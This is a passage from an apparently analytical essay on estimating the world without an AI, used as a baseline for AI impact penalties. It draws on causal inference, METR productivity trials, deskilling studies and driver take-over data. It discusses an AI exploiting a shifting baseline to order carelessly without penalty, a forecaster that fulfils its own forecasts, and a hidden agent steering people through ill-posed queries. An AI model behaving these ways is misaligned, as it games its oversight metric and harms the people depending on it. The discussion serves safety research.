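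Errors in the model don't cancel, because every simulated household shares them. If the true chance of shopping is 20%, the forecast is off by 1,000 households. Another shared error is too little variety. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) finds that when a language model plays people one at a time, too many of them give the model's default answer. In the extreme case, every simulated household takes the most likely action, which is to wait, so the simulation has no shoppers instead of 3,000. Better information about individuals reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In Park and colleagues' study, the spread of simulated survey answers was 70% of the real spread when the model had only demographics, and 87% when it had interviews and surveys. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* finds that gains in individual accuracy don't reliably carry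 over to the population.

*Distribution-First Population Simulation* addresses this problem by modeling the spread of responses directly and then assigning the responses to individual characters. For the grocery service, the designer would first estimate that 30% of households shop on the first day, then decide which ones. This works less well when people affect each other. If thousands of extra customers empty the shops on Monday, the share of households that shop on Tuesday depends on Monday's share, and the designer has to simulate at least some of the interaction.

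Totals can also hide harm. Suppose that without the AI the nurse's order would serve 90 patients and miss 10 who need an unusual dose. The AI's order also serves 90 but misses 10 different patients. A penalty on the change in the total would be zero, although ten people go without medicine because of the AI. The coarse facts that Armstrong and Levinstein propose to compare can miss this kind of harm. They accept this because they aim to catch an AI before it makes sweeping changes to the world. The designer of a clinic's ordering system would probably want to compare outcomes for each patient.

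Sometimes one person decides the outcome, so there is no total to predict. A single nurse determines whether the clinic has medicine, and a manager alone decides whether to cancel a service. Even a perfect model would leave some doubt about what they would do. Park and colleagues' participants gave the same survey answer two weeks later only 79.5% of the time, so a forecast about one person should usually be a probability. For the nurse, this probability $p$ is estimated from how nurses in similar clinics behave, adjusted for what this nurse knows.

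## How can the world without the AI be estimated once the AI has shaped the data?

A designer can estimate how often nurses notice low stock by looking at similar clinics, as long as some still order by hand. Once most clinics have an ordering AI, their records mainly show what nurses do when the AI checks the stock.

Statisticians treat this as a problem of missing outcomes. Let $Y_i(1)$ be the number of patients that clinic $i$ serves with the AI and $Y_i(0)$ the number it would serve without it. Let $A_i$ be 1 if the clinic has the AI and 0 if it doesn't. The clinic's records then contain

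$$Y_i = A_i\,Y_i(1) + (1-A_i)\,Y_i(0)$$

An impact penalty requires $Y_i(0)$, which is not recorded when the AI is running. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026), which is about simulators for self-driving cars, explains that the standard method for a single case is to infer the hidden circumstances from what happened, replace the action, and run the same causal model forward. In the clinic, the hidden circumstance is how attentive the nurse was that week. We can learn almost nothing about that from a week in which the AI did the ordering, so the method mostly returns what the designer already assumed about the nurse.

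### Why people without the AI are a poor match

The obvious substitute is a clinic that doesn't have the AI. The difference between the two groups' averages has two parts:

$$E[Y \mid A=1] - E[Y \mid A=0] = \underbrace{E[Y(1)-Y(0) \mid A=1]}_{\text{effect of the AI}} + \underbrace{E[Y(0) \mid A=1] - E[Y(0) \mid A=0]}_{\text{difference without any AI}}$$

Suppose short-staffed clinics buy the AI and serve 100 patients with it, but would have served only 70 without it. Clinics that don't have the AI serve 90. The AI adds 30 patients, but the difference between the two groups is only 10, because the clinics that bought it would otherwise have served 20 fewer patients than the others ($70 - 90 = -20$). A designer who uses 90 as the baseline would penalize an order that serves 75 patients for a loss of 15, although these clinics would have served only 70 without the AI.

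Wider adoption makes the second part harder to control, because the clinics without the AI become fewer and more unusual. If only 20 of 1,000 clinics still order by hand, they may be the ones whose nurses are best at it. Once they all buy the AI, no clinics without it are left for comparison.

The AI can also change the lives of people who don't use it. In a town where 90% of households get AI grocery deliveries and the local shop has closed, a household without the AI might have to drive to the next town for food and go without it 2 days a week. If nobody had the AI, the shop would be open and the household would go 0 days without food. If $g$ is the share of other households that use the AI, then household $i$ goes $Y_i(0, g)$ days a week without food when it doesn't use the AI, so $Y_i(0, 0.9) = 2$ and $Y_i(0, 0) = 0$. When a short delivery leaves a household without food for 2 days, the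 penalty is 0 against the first baseline and 2 against the second.

Even a perfect comparison with today's non-users shows only what happens when one household goes without the AI while its neighbours keep using it. To find out what happens when nobody has the AI, a designer needs to observe whole towns without it.

### Five designs and the idle worlds they estimate

Researchers have several ways to estimate what would have happened without the AI. Each relies on different assumptions and corresponds to a different meaning of "the AI does nothing".

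| Design | Where the missing outcome comes from | Main assumption | Idle world it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old records | the same clinic before the AI | nothing else has changed | nobody has built the AI |
| Group without the AI | clinics that a lottery leaves out | the other clinics' AIs don't affect them | this clinic never got it, but others did |
| Staggered introduction | clinics still waiting for it | both groups would have changed by the same amount | it hasn't arrived yet |
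| Synthetic comparison group | a weighted mix of clinics without it | a mix that matched before still matches | this clinic never got it, but others did |
| Planned pause | the same clinic with the AI off | one period doesn't affect the next | people who rely on it lose it for a while |

Of these, only old records can show a world before anyone had the AI, which an initial inaction baseline usually requires. But they go out of date. After five years the clinic has new staff, new medicines and perhaps twice as many patients, and a designer has to guess how to adjust for these changes.

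Assigning the AI by lottery fixes the selection problem, because it makes the groups with and without the AI alike on average before the AI arrives. The groups can still affect each other. A lottery also can't show how people behave when an AI they trust stops acting, since the group without the AI never came to trust it.

When an AI's introduction is staggered, the organisations still waiting for it can be used to estimate what the early adopters would have done without it. Suppose the early clinics served 80 patients before they got the AI and 100 afterwards, while the clinics still waiting went from 70 to 76 over the same months. Without the AI, the early clinics would have served an estimated $80 + (76 - 70) = 86$ patients. This estimate can be wrong if the waiting clinics already behave differently because they know the AI is coming, for example by not replacing a nurse who leaves.

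Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, applied this design to AI coding tools, using 300 million work events from 718 firms. Coding assistants and coding agents both made programmers more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to the firms' software output. When programmers used agents, their colleagues took longer to review the code, sent more of it back for revision and wrote more comments. This is a good reason to compare whole firms, because a comparison inside one firm would overstate the AI's benefit if programmers without AI slowed down to review their colleagues' AI-written code.

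A synthetic comparison group is useful for studying a single clinic that no other clinic resembles. Suppose the clinic served 80, 84 and 90 patients in the three months before it got the AI. In those months, one clinic without the AI served 70, 72 and 80 patients, and another served 90, 96 and 100. The average of these two matches the first clinic exactly. If they serve 78 and 98 patients a month later, the estimate for the first clinic without its AI is 88. Three months of agreement could easily be luck, so in practice the method needs a long history, as well as clinics that still don't have the AI.

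A pause needs no other clinics. Its results depend on how long it lasts and whether people know about it. The household from the earlier example would rather go 3 days without food than reorganise its shopping for a single week, so eight separate one-week pauses would show 24 days without food. If the household knew that the service would be off for eight weeks in a row, it would reorganise and might not go hungry. An unannounced pause is the only design in the table that can show what people do when the AI silently fails, but running one in a clinic means letting some patients go without medicine. The results of any pause also include the effect of skills that people have lost since the AI arrived.

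### Developers who would rather not work without AI

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has run into most of these difficulties while measuring how much AI helps programmers. Its first trial is described by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects on which they had worked for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. The effect is the percentage change in completion time:

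$$S = \frac{E[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{E[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1$$

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economics experts predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the developers thought it had cut their time by 20%.

The trial used tools from the first half of 2025, so the 19% is of little use for judging current ones. The more lasting result for a designer is that people who had just worked both with and without the AI were wrong about the direction of the difference. An impact penalty that relied on their account of the world without the AI would have had the wrong sign.

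In August 2025 METR started a larger trial with 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust its results. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). But more developers than before refused to take part, because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had chosen not to submit some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

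METR caused some of this itself by cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Tasks were already missing from the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant says they didn't submit tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

A trial can miss nearly all of the AI's effect if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. One developer in the second trial avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose half of a developer's tasks are like that, and the other half take 2 hours either way. The average task takes 11 hours without AI and 2 hours with it, a reduction of 82%. If the developer submits only the other half, the trial will show no effect. A designer who used that trial for a baseline would conclude that the idle world is much like the actual one and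 set the penalty for the AI's work far too low.

For this reason, METR thinks its new estimates are probably a lower bound. It is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, as well as trials in which each developer works entirely with AI or entirely without it. Such trials would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer would probably agree to take part.

METR's latest pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem by giving everybody AI, which should make recruitment easier. It randomly assigned people to a newer model, Fable 5, or an older one, Opus 4.6, for eight hours of work on the same task. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. But the baseline is now the world with the previous AI, which has the same weakness as the dull policy suggested earlier.

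### Asking people what they would have done

A designer can ask people who won't work without AI to imagine doing so. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. They estimated that it made them 3 times as fast.

A speedup on a task can overstate the AI's value, because in the idle world people might not do the task at all. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, but the researcher wouldn't have bothered, because the dashboard isn't important. Epoch AI, a research group, makes the same point about its own estimates for programmers, which rely on language models to judge how long the work would have taken without AI. Without AI, engineers would build less or build something different,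 so the estimated time saving is an upper bound. Replaying people's recorded actions in the idle world would therefore wrongly show the researcher spending weeks on an unimportant dashboard.

METR is wary of its respondents' answers. It looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. In the two cases where it could see the finished work, it was confident the person had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

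The survey also asked how much pay people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of salary. METR suggests making such questions more serious by taking away some respondents' access for a month. A designer could use this planned pause to watch what people did without the AI instead of asking them. A company could run one more easily than an outside researcher, but its employees would know that the AI was coming back and might put off work until then.

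Another option is to record what people intend to do just before the AI acts. *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) proposed this for a different purpose, to help the AI choose better. In the paper's simulated hospital, a physician decides on a treatment after seeing a patient's mood and financial situation, which the AI can't see. An AI that knew exactly how the treatments worked but ignored the physician did no better than choosing at random. The physician alone did worse than random, yet an AI that first looked at the physician's intended treatment did better than every alternative. The intention helped because it carried information about the patient that the AI lacked.

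In the clinic, the nurse could write down an order each week before seeing the AI's. After a year, the designer would have a year of manual orders from a period when the AI was running. No patient would miss out, and the designer would not need a comparison group. However, the record would show only the nurse's decisions, not what would follow from them in the idle world, and a nurse may take less care over an order that nobody will send. The nurse would also have to keep checking the shelves, so the record would be a poor guide to a clinic where the nurse has stopped checking, though keeping up the checks might be worthwhile in itself.

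### Learning about users who have never been without a recommender

Recommender systems are the closest worked example. A platform has records of what it showed its users and what they chose, but usually no records of the same people without it. Carroll and colleagues, whose penalty for shifting people's tastes came up earlier, tried to estimate from records of what users saw and chose how their tastes would have developed if the system had picked content at random.

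Their training data consisted of 7,500 simulated users' histories, each ten steps long, from a mixture of recommenders. A neural network learned to predict each user's next choice, but it had to do so by way of the user's tastes. With $s$ for the items on offer, $x$ for the choices and $u$ for the user's tastes, the prediction is

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t+1}, x_{0:t}) = \sum_{u} P(x_{t+1} \mid u, s_{t+1})\; P(u \mid s_{0:t}, x_{0:t})$$

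The network learns which tastes are likely given a user's history. The researchers have to assume a fixed formula for how tastes lead to choices. To estimate the world without the recommender, they repeatedly offered the model random content, drew a choice from its predictions and added that choice to the history.

For a group of 1,000 users, the network's estimate of how tastes would drift under random content was close to the true drift, even though the researchers had not trained it on that situation. Its predictions also remained fairly accurate when the assumed formula was wrong, though it predicted choices less accurately. That drop could alert a real platform to the error, because the platform can check predictions of choices but can't observe tastes.

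As with the totals, the errors in this estimate are larger for manipulative software. Judged by the tastes users would naturally have had, the content that the unpenalized software showed them was worth −1.09, but the model estimated 2.05, which has the wrong sign. For the penalized software, the true value was 4.57 and the estimate was 3.88.

This approach compares different recommenders instead of comparing users with non-users, so it can work even when everybody uses one. It depends on having records from varied systems. Carroll and colleagues expect real platforms to have such records, since companies change their algorithms often. A clinic that has used only one ordering AI, which always orders on Monday, does not have them.

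For the idle world, Carroll and colleagues would ideally use the tastes people would develop if they could see and consider all content directly. Their practical substitute is random content, but the user still opens the app every evening. Someone who had never had the app might have spent those evenings reading a newspaper or talking to friends, and the records contain nothing about that.

### When the forecast changes the people

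So far the AI's actions have shaped the data, but a forecast can do so as well. Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, give the example of a navigation app that predicts a traffic jam. Drivers avoid the road, and the jam doesn't happen. In another of their examples, a job centre predicts that someone will be unemployed for a long time and therefore offers them training, which helps them find work. They write the process as

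$$d_t = \mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1}, \theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the prediction model in use at time $t$, $d_t$ describes the population that results, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the unknown rule by which people respond. Each new model learns from people who have already reacted to the last one. Using German labour market records, Rodemann and colleagues illustrate a trade-off that follows from this. The more people the job centres send to training because of the predictions, the weaker the guarantee that a model trained on a sample will be accurate for the whole population.

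Something similar can happen to a baseline that a designer regularly updates. Suppose the designer pauses the clinic's AI for a week every January and correctly measures $p$, the probability that the nurse notices low stock. As before, the AI earns 30 for any order, the scale factor is 1, and the penalty is the absolute difference from the average idle world.

| Year | Measured $p$ | Penalty, careful order | Penalty, careless order | What the AI does | What the nurse then does |
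|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 20 | 30 | orders carefully | stops checking |
| 2 | 0.2 | 50 | 0 | orders carelessly | starts checking again |
| 3 | 0.8 | 20 | 30 | orders carefully | stops checking |

Every forecast in the table is accurate, but the clinic still runs short of medicine every second year. Careful orders make the nurse trust the AI, and that trust lowers the baseline, so careless orders then incur no penalty. Keeping the year 1 figure as the baseline would break this cycle, which is an argument for an initial inaction baseline. However, that figure will become less accurate as the clinic changes.

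### Asking a predictor to leave itself out

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed an AI that could be asked about the idle world directly. Their "Scientist AI" would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would have no goals of its own. A user could ask how likely a future event is, assuming that the AI's answer has no influence, for example because somebody deletes the answer at once.

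The reason for the assumption is that a forecaster with influence can make its own forecasts come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil at the World Cup who predicts a loss and then throws the game. An AI that forecasts its own baseline has a similar incentive, because a forecast closer to the actual outcome means a smaller penalty. A separate predictor that gains nothing from the answer seems much safer. In the clinic, the designer might ask it, "How many patients will get their medicine next week if somebody deletes the AI's order?"

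Bengio and colleagues concede that the method breaks down when the question contradicts the training data. The answer is a conditional probability,

$$P(Y \mid C) = \frac{P(Y, C)}{P(C)}$$

where $C$ is the assumption in the question. If the data rule out $C$, the fraction is $0/0$, and every answer fits the training objective equally well. Their concern is that a hidden agent inside the AI could use this freedom to steer people. They suggest having a second copy of the AI check whether revealing the answer would do harm. This may prevent a dangerous answer, but it does nothing to make the answer right.

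Questions about next week are fairly safe, because no data about next week exist yet, but questions about the past are harder. If the records show that the AI's order arrived on 3 March, the supposition that nobody received it contradicts them. A designer could avoid this by giving the predictor only the records from before the AI arrived, but the predictor would then have to forecast several years ahead without knowing about last winter's flu outbreak. Even where the conditional probability is well defined, a predictor that has seen no weeks without the AI has to rely mostly on its initial assumptions.

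A later version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), handles part of this differently. It treats the release of a prediction as an intervention, a change made to the world from outside, so that the question of what follows has a single answer. The system compares the odds of harm if it releases its prediction with the odds if it releases none. If releasing it would raise the logarithm of the odds by more than a set threshold, the system withholds the prediction.

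This baseline of inaction includes what other people do. Suppose answering carries a 2% risk of harm and staying silent carries a 1% risk. Answering then raises the log-odds of harm by about 0.7, and a strict threshold would block the answer. If users who get no answer turn to a less careful chatbot that carries the same 2% risk, the rise is 0 and the system releases the answer. To decide correctly, the system needs to know where users go when it stays silent. Bengio and colleagues' guarantees are relative to what the data support, and do not settle whether the data are good enough for recognising the relevant hazards. Data from users who have nearly always had an answer would contain few examples of what they do without one.

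## What do people do when an automated system stops?

There are few records of how people manage without an AI when they have nearly always had one. But automated systems sometimes stop, and researchers sometimes switch them off on purpose. To use that evidence in a baseline, a designer can separately estimate whether people notice that the system has stopped, whether they act in time, how well they do the task themselves, and whether they turn to another automated system instead.

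For the clinic, let $n$ be the probability that the nurse notices that the AI has placed no order, and $\tau$ the probability that a nurse who has noticed gets an order in before the medicine runs out. Let $h$ be the number of patients that the nurse's order serves. Finally, let $m$ be the probability that the clinic uses another machine instead, whose order serves $x$ patients. With leftover stock for 40 patients, the average baseline is

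$$b = m\,x + (1-m)\big[\,n\tau\,h + (1-n\tau)\,40\,\big]$$

In the earlier examples $m$ was 0, $h$ was 90 and $p$ was the product $n\tau$.

### Noticing

Most of the careful measurements come from automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of how quickly drivers take back control after an alert or a dangerous event on the road. In some experiments, drivers who got an alert were 0.58 seconds faster on average than drivers who had to spot the danger themselves. In a few comparisons, drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to alerts that used sound or vibration than to purely visual ones. Drivers with their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer than drivers who were awake with nothing else to do.

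Drivers also react more slowly when they don't have to watch the road. The average reaction time was 2.14 seconds with partial automation, where the driver has to monitor the road, and 2.80 seconds at the higher levels, where the driver may look away. These averages come from different experiments, but Zhang and colleagues still found slower reactions at the higher levels after adjusting for urgency, the kind of alert and other conditions.

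A driver can tell within seconds that a car has stopped steering, but the clinic's staff would have no sign that their AI had stopped until the shelf was empty. There seems to be no good measurement of how long people take to notice such a failure in a chatbot or a medical AI. Researchers who take these tools away usually tell people first. A designer's value for $n$ is therefore close to a guess, unless the clinic has records of past failures or is willing to pause the AI without warning.

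It may be easier to raise $n$ than to estimate it. A separate alarm that rings whenever no order has gone out by Friday would put $n$ close to 1, however much the nurse trusts the AI. The alarm has to be separate because an alarm sounded by the AI would also be silent in the idle world.

### From three seconds to never

Across 520 experimental conditions and 4,556 participants, Zhang and colleagues found an average take-over time of 2.72 seconds. Averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, which suggests that people take longer when they have more time. In paired comparisons, a larger time budget added 1.35 seconds. The average was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations of low urgency.

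A take-over time therefore depends on the demands of the situation as well as the driver's ability, and Zhang and colleagues want future research to separate the two. Until then, designers should be careful about applying a time measured in one situation to another, since people would take over faster in an emergency than with a long countdown.

Two other effects were about as large. Drivers holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer to take over, and drivers were 1.00 second faster on their second takeover than on their first. If practice helps that much, people will be slowest to take over from a machine that almost never stops.

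The averages also don't show how slow the slowest drivers were, and those drivers matter most for a forecast of harm. Martens and Zhang, who both worked on the pooled analysis, point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that individual drivers could have been much slower than the means, and that collisions happen among the outliers. Conditions with a slower average also had a much wider spread (a correlation of 0.82). The analysis covers only how soon drivers intervened, not how well they drove afterwards. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five used real cars. Volunteers in a simulator probably expect something to happen, so real drivers may well be slower.

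Office work has a different timescale. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten heavy users of chatbots in South Korea to do without them for four working days and to write a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use one. The participants searched the web, which now seemed laborious, and asked other people, which felt like imposing on them, though some found the human help better. They often underestimated how long a task would take. Some accepted lower quality, such as a graduate student who normally had ChatGPT revise her English emails to her professor and decided they didn't have to be perfect. Some put tasks off until the study was over or dropped them.

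For the dropped tasks, $\tau$ is zero. This agrees with METR and Epoch AI's suspicion that people in the idle world might do little of the work they now do with AI. But ten volunteers are too few to show how common this is. The participants knew they would have their chatbots back after four days, so waiting was often sensible. One student said she wouldn't have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week, and the same kind of selection affected METR's trial.

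Studying a real outage would avoid both problems, since nobody volunteers for one or knows when it will end. In November 2025 a failure at Cloudflare, a company whose network carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT around the world. Oh and colleagues cite news coverage of the trouble this caused at work, but nobody seems to have measured and published what users did during that or any other unplanned chatbot outage.

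### How well people do the task alone

The best-known evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen. In 2025 *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* published a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had started using such software. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, 19 experienced doctors performed 795 colonoscopies without AI in the three months before the software arrived and 648 without AI in the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

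That is a relative fall of about 21%, and the confidence interval for the absolute drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study compared two periods without randomization, so a change in the patients or the season might explain some of the drop. The review found no other direct evidence on how doctors perform without AI after getting used to it.

A trial in Norway has since found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they had it, and after it was removed. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

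| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Odds ratio, after vs before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The odds ratios adjust for differences between the doctors but not between their patients. A ratio of 1 means no change. The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI and returned to their original level afterwards.

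The two studies may not conflict as much as they seem to. The adjusted odds ratio in the Polish study was 0.69, and its interval (0.53 to 0.89) overlaps with the one for Norway's experienced doctors. Those Norwegian doctors also gained nothing measurable from the software, so they may never have come to depend on it. Other small studies are more encouraging. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, but they followed only six doctors. A commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also calls the study's results reassuring. On this evidence, a loss of skill after a few months with AI is possible but far from established.

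The difference can change which order has the lower penalty. Suppose the clinic's nurse still notices shortages and orders in time with probability $p = 0.95$. If the nurse's skill is intact, as in Norway, the nurse's order serves 90 patients and the baseline is 87.5. The careful order then has a penalty of 12.5 and the careless one 37.5. If the nurse has lost a fifth of the skill, as in Poland, the order serves about 71 patients and the baseline falls to about 69. The penalty is then about 31 for the careful order and 19 for the careless one. Spotting polyps and ordering medicine are different skills, so neither study gives the right value of $h$ for a nurse. But in this example, the careless order has the lower penalty if $h$ falls from 90 to below 77.

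People who start a job after the AI arrives may never acquire the skill, and here the experimental evidence is stronger. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software developers two tasks that required a programming library new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that employs Tamkin, the group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks.

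Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Average scores were between 65% and 86% in the three patterns where people kept thinking, for instance by asking for explanations, and between 24% and 39% in the other three. People chose their own way of working, so some of this difference may come from the people rather than the method.

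Two other studies are consistent with this. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles without help, then with simulated AI help on request, then without help again. They asked more often when help was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI-assisted practice were associated with slower growth in skill, except among users on the rosters of two elite competitions. Again, people chose whether to use AI, so weaker learners may have used it more.

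The fallback in a baseline can therefore get worse through staff turnover, even if no individual forgets anything. If a designer estimates $h$ from nurses who ordered by hand for years, the estimate will be too high for a clinic where half of the nurses have only worked with the AI.

### Turning to another machine

In 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw a leading model at a few hours' notice or less. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 the company received an export control directive barring foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both for all customers and left its other models running. Access returned on July 1.

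In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) measured what 297 Fable 5 users then did on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Programmers propose changes as pull requests, which somebody merges into the project. Claude's coding tool can add a line that names the model, so Hua could see which one a programmer had used.

| Period | Pull requests naming Fable 5 |
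|---|---|
| Three days when it was available | 82.3% |
| Suspension | 0.9% |
| Two weeks after its return | 26.9% |

During the suspension, 74.6% of the pull requests named Opus 4.8, an older Claude model that scored about 11 points lower than Fable 5 on a standard coding test. The switch took less than a day. Output hardly changed. These developers opened 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who had stayed on Opus 4.8 and estimated that having Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points. The interval ran from −1.4 to 4.3, so the effect might be zero.

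This is the best available measurement of people losing an AI model without warning, but it covers an easy case. The developers had had Fable 5 for three days, which is hardly enough time to start relying on it, and they could pick a close substitute from a menu. Merging is also a weak test of quality. In a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, 95% of the merges were done by the person who wrote the change, and more than nine in ten of all the pull requests were merged. Nobody seems to have measured what users of Mythos 5 did.

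The low figure after the model's return shows that people don't simply go back to their old habits when a machine comes back. Hua's data don't explain why. A designer who models the idle world as a temporary gap, after which everything resumes, would get this wrong.

In the clinic, a substitute machine can affect the baseline more than the nurse does. Suppose $p$ is 0.6, so that the nurse alone would give a baseline of 70 patients, and the clinic turns to another machine three times in four. If that machine orders carefully and serves 100 patients, the baseline is 92.5, and the penalties are 7.5 for the careful order and 42.5 for the careless one. If it orders carelessly and serves 50, the baseline is 55, and the penalties are 45 for the careful order and 5 for the careless one. This machine has its own way of ordering, whereas the replacement AI in Turner's objection copied the first AI's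 order.

Even a recommended substitute can behave quite differently from the system it replaces. Groq, a company that runs open AI models for other firms, recommends a replacement when it retires a model. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) compares one such pair on 50 cases that a model had to approve or decline. The retired model approved 23 and its replacement approved 6. Nineteen decisions changed, 18 of them from approval to refusal. The two models ran with different settings, which may explain part of the gap, and 50 cases is a small sample. Still, a designer shouldn't assume that switching systems leaves outcomes unchanged, even if the total amount of work stays the same, as it did for Hua's developers.

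A national ban gives people fewer places to go. At the start of April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, and the ban lasted until late that month. Three analyses of the ban have reached three different answers:

- Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied over 8,000 professional GitHub users. The chance that an Italian user published a new software release fell by about half for two working days and then recovered.
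- Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced that paper with a study of over 36,000 users. Less experienced Italians became about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days. Experienced ones did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs.
- *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that the productivity of novices fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. More experienced users showed no significant change.

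Researchers disagree about whether beginners did more or less without the chatbot. The later Kreitmeir and Raschky paper covers only four working days after the ban, which may explain some of the disagreement, and the studies define experience differently. People in Italy could also still use GitHub's coding assistant and rival chatbots, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative signs that people used virtual private networks to get around the ban. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, so few people could have depended on it as heavily as the participants in Oh and colleagues' study did three years later.

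### When nobody can take over in time

Correctly predicting what would happen if an AI stopped doesn't always give a useful baseline. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. A stepwise baseline would then compare the AI's driving with a crash. A baseline in which the AI does nothing from the start doesn't help either if the AI took over from a human driver while the car was already moving.

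How bad the baseline is depends on whether the person in the car can take over. In an invented example, drivers' take-over times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow drivers, with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. A crash does 100 units of damage, and a timely take-over prevents it. The AI keeps control of the car but scrapes a barrier, doing 10 units of damage. The penalty counts only losses relative to the baseline.

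| Time until the crash | Drivers who take over in time | Average damage if the AI is idle | Penalty for the scrape, average baseline | Penalty for the scrape, outcome by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 27% | 73.3 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 4 seconds | 80% | 19.9 | 0 | 8.0 |
| 6 seconds | 96% | 4.4 | 5.6 | 9.6 |

With the average baseline, the AI can scrape the barrier without penalty even when four in five drivers would have prevented the crash. The outcome-by-outcome comparison proposed by Richens and colleagues does better because it counts the drivers who would have avoided any damage. But its penalty also shrinks as drivers have less time to take over. With half a second left, almost nobody could take over, so neither method penalizes anything less than a crash.

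A designer who used only the mean takeover time of 3 seconds would get a different result. If drivers had 4 seconds, the designer would predict that all of them would take over in time, and the scrape would carry the full penalty of 10. If they had 2 seconds, the designer would predict that none would, and the scrape would carry no penalty. The penalty would therefore jump from 0 to 10 at 3 seconds, when it should rise gradually because some drivers take over faster than the mean and others slower.

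Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing inaction with a policy that experts know to be safe. For the car, this might be to sound an alarm, stay in lane and slow to a halt. They say that designing such a policy takes a lot of time and isn't always feasible. They also call safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control an open problem, which researchers must solve before using impact penalties in those tasks.

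That makes people's behavior easier to predict, though the forecast still depends on it. The driver now has perhaps 10 seconds instead of 2, and in the invented group more than 99% would take over by then. Real drivers would probably react more slowly with more time, as those with the 60-second countdown did. The designer would also have to predict how the drivers behind respond when the car brakes on a highway, which the take-over experiments don't cover.

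### Dependence makes carelessness cheaper

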